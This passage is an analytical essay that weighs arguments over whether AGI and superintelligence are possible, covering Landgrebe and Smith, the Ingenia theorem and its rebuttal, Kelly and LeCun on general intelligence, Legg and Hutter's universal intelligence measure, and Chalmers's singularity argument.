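Suppose many people start with $100 each and play two rounds. About a quarter of them win twice and have $225, half win once and have $90, and a quarter lose twice and have $36. The average is $110.25, which is 5 per cent growth per round, but three-quarters of the players have lost money. One win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven has made a profit, and a few extremely lucky players hold most of the money.

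An average over many people therefore poorly predicts what will happen to one of them over time. But the gamble is very easy to model. A program that recorded only players' wealth would find no stable average, while one that recorded the result of each round would soon find the two factors and their probabilities, which never change. So a process can be non-ergodic and still follow a fixed rule that a machine could learn.

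Landgrebe and Smith warn against drawing this conclusion about real complex systems, which in their view lack such regularity. That may be true, but the gamble can't support it. They need a separate reason to think that no stable rules govern how human behaviour changes, or none that a machine could find.

### Training and deployment

They then turn to how machines learn. Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, and they use this average to estimate how often it will go wrong later. The estimate is reliable only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. A shop might train a program on ten years of sales and find that it predicts them almost perfectly. If a new motorway then diverts all the traffic from the street, that accuracy does not guarantee that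 the program will predict next year's sales well.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets after training will never match the ones it learned from. They make the same objection to benchmarks, and cite audits that found errors and leaked answers in some of them. They accept, however, that a faulty benchmark doesn't prove that machines lack the ability it was meant to measure.

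They are right that a good training score guarantees nothing if conditions change. But they need to show that machines will fail, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that. Someone who learned to drive in Spain has no guarantee of coping with Norwegian snow, yet most drivers manage, because brakes and steering still obey the same physics. How well a machine copes with a new situation depends on how much of what it has learned still applies and on whether it can go on learning. The standard formula leaves out further learning because it treats the trained model as fixed.

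Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect that if testers keep writing new questions and leave them out of the training data, machines will be unable to cope with sequences of text they haven't seen before. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message to a chatbot is a sequence nobody has written before, and chatbots answer such messages all the time. Landgrebe and Smith may instead mean new kinds of situation. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also count somewhat against that version, but games with fixed rules are much more like logic systems than a playground full of children is.

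### Universal approximation

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a network with enough units in a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network should be able to approximate it.

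Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, and that training on a finite number of examples may never find it. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions over a bounded range of inputs, while people deal with an open and shifting range of situations, and that human behaviour may not follow any stable function.

The point about training is correct, so the theorem can't show that anyone will succeed. The claim that there is no stable function is less convincing. A woman may give two different answers to the same question because of something that happened in between. If the input includes her whole history as well as the question, a single function could still describe both answers. But that input would be enormous, and nobody could collect more than a tiny fraction of the possible examples, so training would still be a problem. The dispute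 is about whether anyone can find the right network, since Landgrebe and Smith themselves conclude that what a network can represent isn't the bottleneck.

### Simulating a physical brain

Another reply comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This goes beyond the older Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only the calculations a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary computer can't meet his standard for quantum systems. If he was right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain and everything it does.

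Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture. They also argue that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. For a brain, that state includes roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them, which nobody could measure. They say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and wouldn't predict what an open environment will do next.

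This last objection requires more of a machine than human intelligence provides. A person also lives through only one course of events and can't predict an open environment. If a simulation of that person responded to new events as well as she would have, it would already match a human being. In any case, copying a brain is only one of several possible routes to AI.

The objection about measurement is much stronger, but it is a practical one. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once somebody knows the equations, only that people can't obtain the equations and starting conditions. They therefore leave open whether some possible program is as intelligent as a person, but deny that anyone could work out what it is. People might, however, find such a program without working it out from measurements of a brain. Training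 a neural network searches through possible programs, and the developers don't need to know in advance how the successful one will work.

### Rapaport's objections

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a review of the book's first edition, Rapaport draws attention to one of its premises, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. In his terms, a program simulates an ability if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. A pocket calculator simulates a child's multiplication without emulating it, and its answers are no worse for that.

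Rapaport argues that AGI requires only human-level ability. A machine doesn't even have to match any particular person exactly, because human intelligence covers a range and the machine only has to fall within it. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. Writing about self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. He replies that human drivers don't have it, and that the sensible comparison is the number of serious accidents. He borrows a more general point from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model leaves things out and that thinking must too, because a mind that tried to take in every detail of its surroundings would never act.

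Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection, and say that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. This is hard to reconcile with their view that LLMs are partial models of human abilities. The apparent failure of one of their claims about conversation also counts against it. Rapaport quotes their statement that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation taken as a whole. He thinks ChatGPT arguably gave such replies, although he doesn't believe it understood them, and he doubted that neural networks alone would ever be enough for AGI.

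Rapaport's most important objection is to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". Rapaport accepts that people may not know how to model them now, but replies that this doesn't show nobody ever could. Proving the stronger claim would take something like the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith don't offer. They say that success would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled this out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

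The book compares AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, which nobody expects future engineers to build. But physicists can name the laws that a perpetual-motion machine would break, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to do the same for an intelligent machine. The difficulty of modelling complex systems isn't such a law, since a machine could work without a model of that kind. The builders of early steam engines had no complete theory of turbulence or even of heat. Still, Rapaport's ladder analogy shows only that other routes to AGI are possible, and he doesn't claim that anyone has built a system that gets there.

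### How brains cope with a changing world

If no machine can cope with a non-ergodic world, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain how brains do. As materialists, they have to attribute this to some physical process. They say the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and "that is what we call intelligence". In their 2026 paper they add that much of human behaviour depends on an unconscious practical intelligence, for which they think no training data could ever exist.

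This describes the ability but doesn't explain why only living things can have it. Their reason is that a brain is a complex system, while a computer is a logic system that follows fixed rules. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), doubts that this difference supports their conclusion. He mentions the Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules determine which squares on a grid are filled at each step. The patterns can become so intricate that people have to run the program to find out what it will do. A system built on fixed rules can therefore behave in ways that nobody can predict from a formula.

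Evolution is also a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Natural selection produced brains by keeping what worked, without a mathematical model of anything. Training a neural network also keeps what works, and developers write no equations for conversation or common sense. Landgrebe and Smith could object that training rewards only success on past examples. But natural selection also rewarded only past success, and it still produced animals that can deal with things their ancestors never met.

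Simon reconstructs an argument from their work that depends on the word "cope". According to this argument, people cope with complex systems, but a computer could cope only if it had adequate models of them, which it can't have, so human intelligence isn't computation. Simon replies that if coping means doing as well as somebody with adequate models would, people don't cope, because nobody can reliably beat the stock market or forecast the weather a month ahead. If coping means something easier, a computer might also manage it with rough models. NASA, for instance, landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home, although no general formula gives the exact paths of several bodies that attract one another.

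Landgrebe and Smith say they never made this argument and agree it is flawed. But if they don't think coping requires adequate models, it is unclear why a machine would need them.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the argument starts from much more generous assumptions. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data about what people do in different situations, free access to every learning method that anyone will ever invent, and an assurance that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and her co-authors call her task AI-by-Learning:

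- **Given:** a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it, and a limit K on the size of the program.
- **Task:** find a program no larger than K that behaves like a person noticeably more often than random choice would.

In symbols, the program A has to meet this condition:

probability that A's behaviour in a situation is human-like ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ all possible behaviours) + ε(n)

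n is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in a given situation. A program that chose at random would look human 1 per cent of the time. If the description is 100 symbols long and the margin is 1/n, a program that looked human 2 per cent of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

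According to the theorem, this task is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. Even for a short description, with n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproved but widely accepted assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

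The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given examples, each a string of n zeros and ones with a single digit as its label, and is told that either a small, fast program can predict every label or no small program can do appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

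Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that it produces on new examples, repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
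5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara proved to be impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

They conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades can be no more than a "decoy". It may seem human in casual use, but it will differ from people in an enormous number of situations, and careful tests will reveal this. They believe the same of single abilities such as language or reasoning, since each can deal with an unlimited variety of situations.

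### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disputes one assumption in the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and her co-authors introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently.

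Step 2 of the proof depends on this change. Dr Ingenia's method is supposed to learn how people behave, but nobody has shown that such a method would also work on the strings and labels of an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem.

Limiting D to human behaviour would make the theorem relevant to human-like AI, but would leave a gap in the proof. The appendix to the original paper closes the gap by allowing D to be anything, requiring a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the things that can't be learned.

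Guerzhoy adds that if the proof worked, it would also rule out machines that people have already built. Nothing in the mathematics refers to human beings, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labelling the photographs in the ImageNet collection". The proof would then imply that learning to label them is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same proof would apply to the trivial task of learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

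Problems that are hard in general often have easy special cases, and human behaviour may be one because it is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, almost always obey the rules of chess. A learning method can use such structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for instance, had a design well suited to natural images.

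Van Rooij and her co-authors could reply that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, because people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones that scramble information beyond recovery. Guerzhoy says this would be an interesting result if somebody proved it. It also isn't clear that such cases matter much. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so would hardly show that it was unintelligent. If the examples it learned from included the steps the person took, the procedure might be much easier to learn.

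Children are further evidence that the distribution of human behaviour can be learned. They learn to behave like the people around them within about 20 years, from far less data than Dr Ingenia has. Their success shows that a learner with the right inductive bias can do this in a reasonable time. It doesn't show that a machine could do it from nothing, because children begin with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone will find a suitable bias for a machine. He agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and says only that they haven't proved it infeasible.

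Even a repaired theorem would leave some room for human-like machines. It would show how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but not when the task becomes too hard in practice. Van Rooij and her co-authors accept that very simple situations may be manageable, but they expect trouble well before the complexity of real life.

### Machines that are more capable but not human-like

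Even if the Ingenia theorem were sound for human behaviour, it would apply only to machines that behave like people, because Dr Ingenia succeeds only if her program does what a person might do. The best chess programs beat every human player partly by choosing moves that no human would consider, and each of those moves would count as a failure by this standard. A machine that planned, persuaded and invented better than people might fail the test very often. The theorem also covers only learning from examples of human behaviour, but programs have learned to play chess and Go better than anyone by playing against themselves, without using any human games.

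Landgrebe and Smith's argument also applies to machines that don't resemble people. Such machines don't need a model of the human brain, but Landgrebe and Smith say the world itself is complex and non-ergodic, and every machine that acts in the world has to deal with that.

People also have to deal with human behaviour without adequate models of it. A machine would therefore be more capable than people if its partial models and quick reactions worked better than theirs, even if both often went wrong. Landgrebe and Smith warn that machines will miss puns and give routine answers to urgent cries for help. Rapaport remarks that a machine with these faults might still "rule the world".

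They could answer that dealing with new situations is the ability that matters most in a struggle, since an opponent can keep creating them. If machines were always much worse at this than people, an army or a company run by people would have a real advantage over one run by machines. But the impossibility of modelling a complex system completely doesn't show that machines perform worse than people, because people can't model one completely either.

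## Whether "smarter than humans" has a definite meaning

Some writers object to comparing the intelligence of machines and people at all. In their view, intelligence is a mixture of many abilities that differs from one species or program to the next, so nothing can be more intelligent overall than anything else. If they are right, the prediction that machines will be smarter than humans is neither true nor false, and the same goes for the claim that people will always be ahead.

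### Kelly's argument against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, gave the best-known version of this objection in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017). He thinks people wrongly picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from small animals to geniuses and eventually to machines. He compares this to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans near the top, which he rejects because bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as people have.

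Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Squirrels also find nuts by smell, so this may overstate their memory, but other animals would illustrate the point. Machines' abilities are just as uneven, since a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Kelly expects future machines to think in ways that no living thing does, just as aircraft fly with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping. He would call them alien rather than superior, and he concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

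This conclusion doesn't follow. A sheet of paper measuring 10 by 30 centimetres wouldn't cover one measuring 20 by 20, or be covered by it, so in that sense neither is bigger. But a sheet measuring 40 by 40 would cover both. Some sheets are therefore plainly bigger than others, even though all possible sheets can't be ranked this way from smallest to biggest.

Kelly seems to accept this when he predicts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could turn out to be true or false, so its comparison must mean something. In support, he says that 200 years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each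 thing less well than a specialist.

The argument from trade-offs compares a general machine with specialised machines, but the relevant comparison is with people. A family car is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than a person on foot and carries more. The argument also fits physical machines better than software, because physical machines are hard to combine. A crane joined to a sewing machine would do both jobs badly, whereas one program can call another with little overhead. Yampolskiy (2020) points out in *Human ≠ AGI* that a single AI could contain many specialised algorithms and choose among them.

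A machine might not need to beat people at everything. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book, replies to Kelly with the example of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which are in the same position as his gorillas. His reply does change the subject from intelligence to power, as Kelly could object, but the argument about danger was always about power, and being better at remembering digits gives a species very little of it.

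### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun also objects to the idea of general intelligence. He called it "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people think of themselves as general but are highly specialised. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because the brain has too little memory to explore many lines of play at once.

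Yampolskiy quotes a stranger example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If somebody cut the nerve in infancy and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order, the brain would receive the same information as before. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has done this experiment, but engineers can build a neural network that makes no assumption about which pixels are neighbours, and scrambling the pixels doesn't affect how well it learns. Such a network usually needs more examples to learn ordinary pictures, so the brain's specialisation is useful for the scenes people see.

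Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he called brains "extremely general" because with enough time, memory and data they could in theory learn anything computable. He found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

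LeCun and three co-authors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what people could learn in theory is irrelevant, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

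Hassabis and LeCun are right about different things, as the example of a lamp connected to a panel of switches shows, with no pattern to which settings light it. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, which a patient person with a notebook could learn. Forty switches have about 1.1 trillion, and trying one a second would take some 35,000 years. Hassabis can say that a person lacks only the time and memory to learn them all, and LeCun can say that no actual person ever will. But no computer could learn a patternless panel of 300 switches either, because it has more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. So nothing is general if being general means mastering every possible panel.

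Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem. According to its version for learning, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a learner sees two binary digits and has to guess a third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one of the eight possible strings and by 1 in another, so every method of guessing is right half the time. A method can do better only if its inductive bias suits some problems more than others.

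But the problems people meet are not a random selection of all possible problems, as Chollet pointed out in the paper that proposed his measure. The theorem allows a machine to beat people at every task anyone cares about, as long as it does worse at others, and those others could all be patternless puzzles that nobody ever needs to solve.

LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason not to call human intelligence general, and this is largely how he uses it. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence". On a slide quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he nonetheless predicts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

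Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialised systems to give the best results, and would rather not use the same AI for tasks as different as predicting protein structures and doing laundry. But they allow that a single system might match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Either way, humans would no longer be better than AI at any task.

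### Legg and Hutter's single scale

Kelly complained that nobody had a single measure of intelligence. Ten years earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter began with essentially the definition that Caltech's guide calls common, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula that gives any agent one score:

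Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. It receives observations and rewards, and chooses actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
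- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, with a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are strongly biased towards heads, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and start guessing two.

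The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence and chose the weights so that agents that apply it well score higher on average.

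Some of the resulting scores match ordinary intuitions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards. They don't know how a human would score, but suggest it might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because the brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment.

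The weights have drawn most of the criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

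A more serious problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter say the choice makes little difference, because changing machines alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable machine. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even a 20-bit change alters it by a factor of about a million.

Hutter later helped show how badly this can distort the score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that any behaviour a computer can carry out, such as pressing the same button forever, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. They choose a machine on which one environment is very easy to describe, so that it gets nearly all the weight. This environment behaves normally while the agent keeps pressing the button, but gives no more rewards once the agent does anything else. They conclude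 that the score is "entirely subjective". Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, but researchers have not found a natural one that everybody ought to use.

### Three agents and three environments

An example shows how weights can decide a ranking. Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits (far shorter than any real description), so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A is excellent in the first environment and poor in the others, B is fairly good in all three, and C is better than both in every environment.

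| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5125 | 0.5625 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.775 | 0.7375 |

With the original weights, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525 and narrowly beats B. On a different reference machine, the second environment might be easier to describe than the first, which would swap their weights. B would then win by 0.5625 to 0.35, although neither agent has changed. A wins only if the first weight is more than 1.25 times the other two combined, and no fact about the agents determines whether it should be.

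C wins with both sets of weights, and it would win with any other positive weights. Its lead over B is 0.45 times the first weight plus 0.1 times each of the other two, which is always positive. Kelly's objection applies to the comparison between A and B, where the answer depends on what one chooses to count, but not to comparisons with C. If B stands for people and C for a machine, the machine is ahead with any positive weights.

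This kind of lead is possible only on a limited list of environments. Leike and Hutter also prove that if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent can match another in all of them and beat it in some, because there is always an environment that happens to reward what the apparently weaker agent does. So no machine will ever be better than people at everything, but the exceptions could be environments that nobody will ever encounter.

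A machine might also beat people at nearly every task on a list. Suppose it leads by 0.3 on 99 tasks and trails by 0.6 on the last one. People score higher overall only if the last task has more than a third of the total weight, or about 50 times the average weight of the others. Someone could defend that weighting if the task were important enough, but they would have to explain why it is. Pointing out that intelligence has many dimensions wouldn't be enough.

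### Claims of AGI and the choice of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 preprint by Angshul Majumdar, proves something similar about AGI. Majumdar considers the claim that a machine is an AGI incomplete until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, memory and computing power the machine may use. The frequencies of the tasks, which he calls the task distribution, play the same part as the weights in the example.

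His central result is that every claim of AGI depends on the task distribution. Unless a machine performs equally well at everything, it does some task better than another. If the pass mark is set between its scores on those two tasks, the machine passes when only the task it does better comes up and fails when only the other does.

Majumdar also shows that a machine can stop meeting the definition when the distribution of tasks changes slightly. If the definition lets a machine fail 5 per cent of the time, anyone who knows a task it can't do can make it fall short by having that task come up 6 per cent of the time. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes can do this, but his proof needs a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A machine that rarely fails would still meet the definition after a very small change.

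Another of Majumdar's equations points to an exception to these results, which might seem to support Kelly. Under any distribution over a finite list of tasks, a machine's average score is at least its score on its worst task, and it falls that low when the tester sets only that task. If the pass mark is 0.7, agent C passes under every distribution, since its worst score is 0.8. B's worst score is 0.5, so it would fail under some distributions. Majumdar correctly warns that adding a single very hard task to the list can lower the worst score, so even an agent like C is ahead only on a particular list.

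He also objects to "human-level" as a standard, because people differ greatly in ability, education and access to tools. One answer is to specify which people the machine is compared with. The hardest standard would be the best person at each task, such as Carlsen for chess and perhaps Beethoven for composing. No single human could meet that standard, and a machine that surpassed it would be better than everyone at every task included.

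A system's average performance over all possible problems would be a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that, by that average, a system combining existing programs would already outperform any individual human, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Even if he was right, those programs could not have taken control of anything. He also wrote that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, and that surpassing humans in "a few strategic domains" would be enough.

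For the argument about danger, the list would include planning, invention, persuasion and coordination, and probably some narrower skills such as breaking into computers. With a list like this, "smarter than humans" can have a definite meaning, which is better than the best people at every task listed. The many-dimensions argument refutes the idea that one number can rank all minds, but it doesn't show that people can't be outdone at a named set of tasks. Kelly may still be right that no single machine will outdo people at everything they do, but that is a prediction that needs evidence about how well machines perform those tasks.

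## Whether the human level is a ceiling

A machine might match the best people at every task on such a list and still never surpass them. This would happen if human intelligence were the highest level possible, or the highest anyone could build, and superintelligence would then be impossible.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a careful argument that machines wouldn't stop at the human level. He restates Good's intelligence explosion as a chain of premises that critics can attack one at a time. In his paper, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

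1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. The first two premises are enough to conclude that machines will surpass humans, and the third concerns by how much.

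One of Chalmers's two arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to copy what it does closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could obtain the measurements this would require. Chalmers replies to Penrose that AI needn't be a computer program. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes. To reject the whole approach, someone would have to think that part of the mind isn't physical and that no artificial system could do what this part does. Chalmers has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness isn't physical, but sees little evidence for this stronger view.

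The other support for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar much faster. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Any species that wonders about this must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on a billion others, so the species can infer little about the odds from its own existence. Human intelligence is therefore good evidence that matter can be arranged to think as well as people do, but weaker evidence that people will find such an arrangement.

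### From human level to beyond

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying brains isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Programming and machine learning are easier to extend. Developers who had reached the human level by training a network could improve the training method, train for longer or build a bigger network.

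Chalmers thinks it unlikely that people are at the limit of possible intelligence, or that human designers can build only up to their own level. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently arrived at an upper bound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted on organism.earth, goes further and calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". His reason is that we were the first species to start one. If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, civilisation would have begun soon after they became just clever enough for it, and evolution has had little time to add much since.

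Human heads also have to pass through a birth canal, and human brains have to run on the food people can find. These constraints limited what evolution could produce, but they don't apply to machines. The differences between people are another reason to doubt a ceiling at the human level. If a training method produced a machine as able as an average physicist, it would be odd if no improvement could make it as able as Einstein, and even odder if improvement stopped exactly at his level.

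The third premise is the most disputed. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The 49th generation would then be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, if intelligence can be measured this way. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point.

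Even in that second case, machines pass the human level, though they don't become superintelligent by this route. Critics of the intelligence explosion often show that it might stall, which is a good objection to the third premise but not to the second.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers had anticipated part of this criticism by showing that his argument can do without a single measure of intelligence, which also avoids Kelly's objection. The argument needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with it. He says it is an open question whether skill at programming would bring skill at science or war with it.

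The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar distinction in an extract from his book *2062* on Scroll.in. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people, but this didn't make it better at learning. Walsh also asks why machines should start to improve themselves once they reach the human level. People might build a machine that was cleverer than they are but not clever enough to build a better one. He may be right, but that machine would already be more intelligent than people.

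*Superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes another argument, from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them has been able to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100. This is a fair warning that being intelligent doesn't mean knowing how to create intelligence. But developers can change a million connections in a neural network, test the result and undo the change if it was a mistake, which nobody can do with a person's brain. They have been making networks more capable for years, even though they can't do the same for one another.

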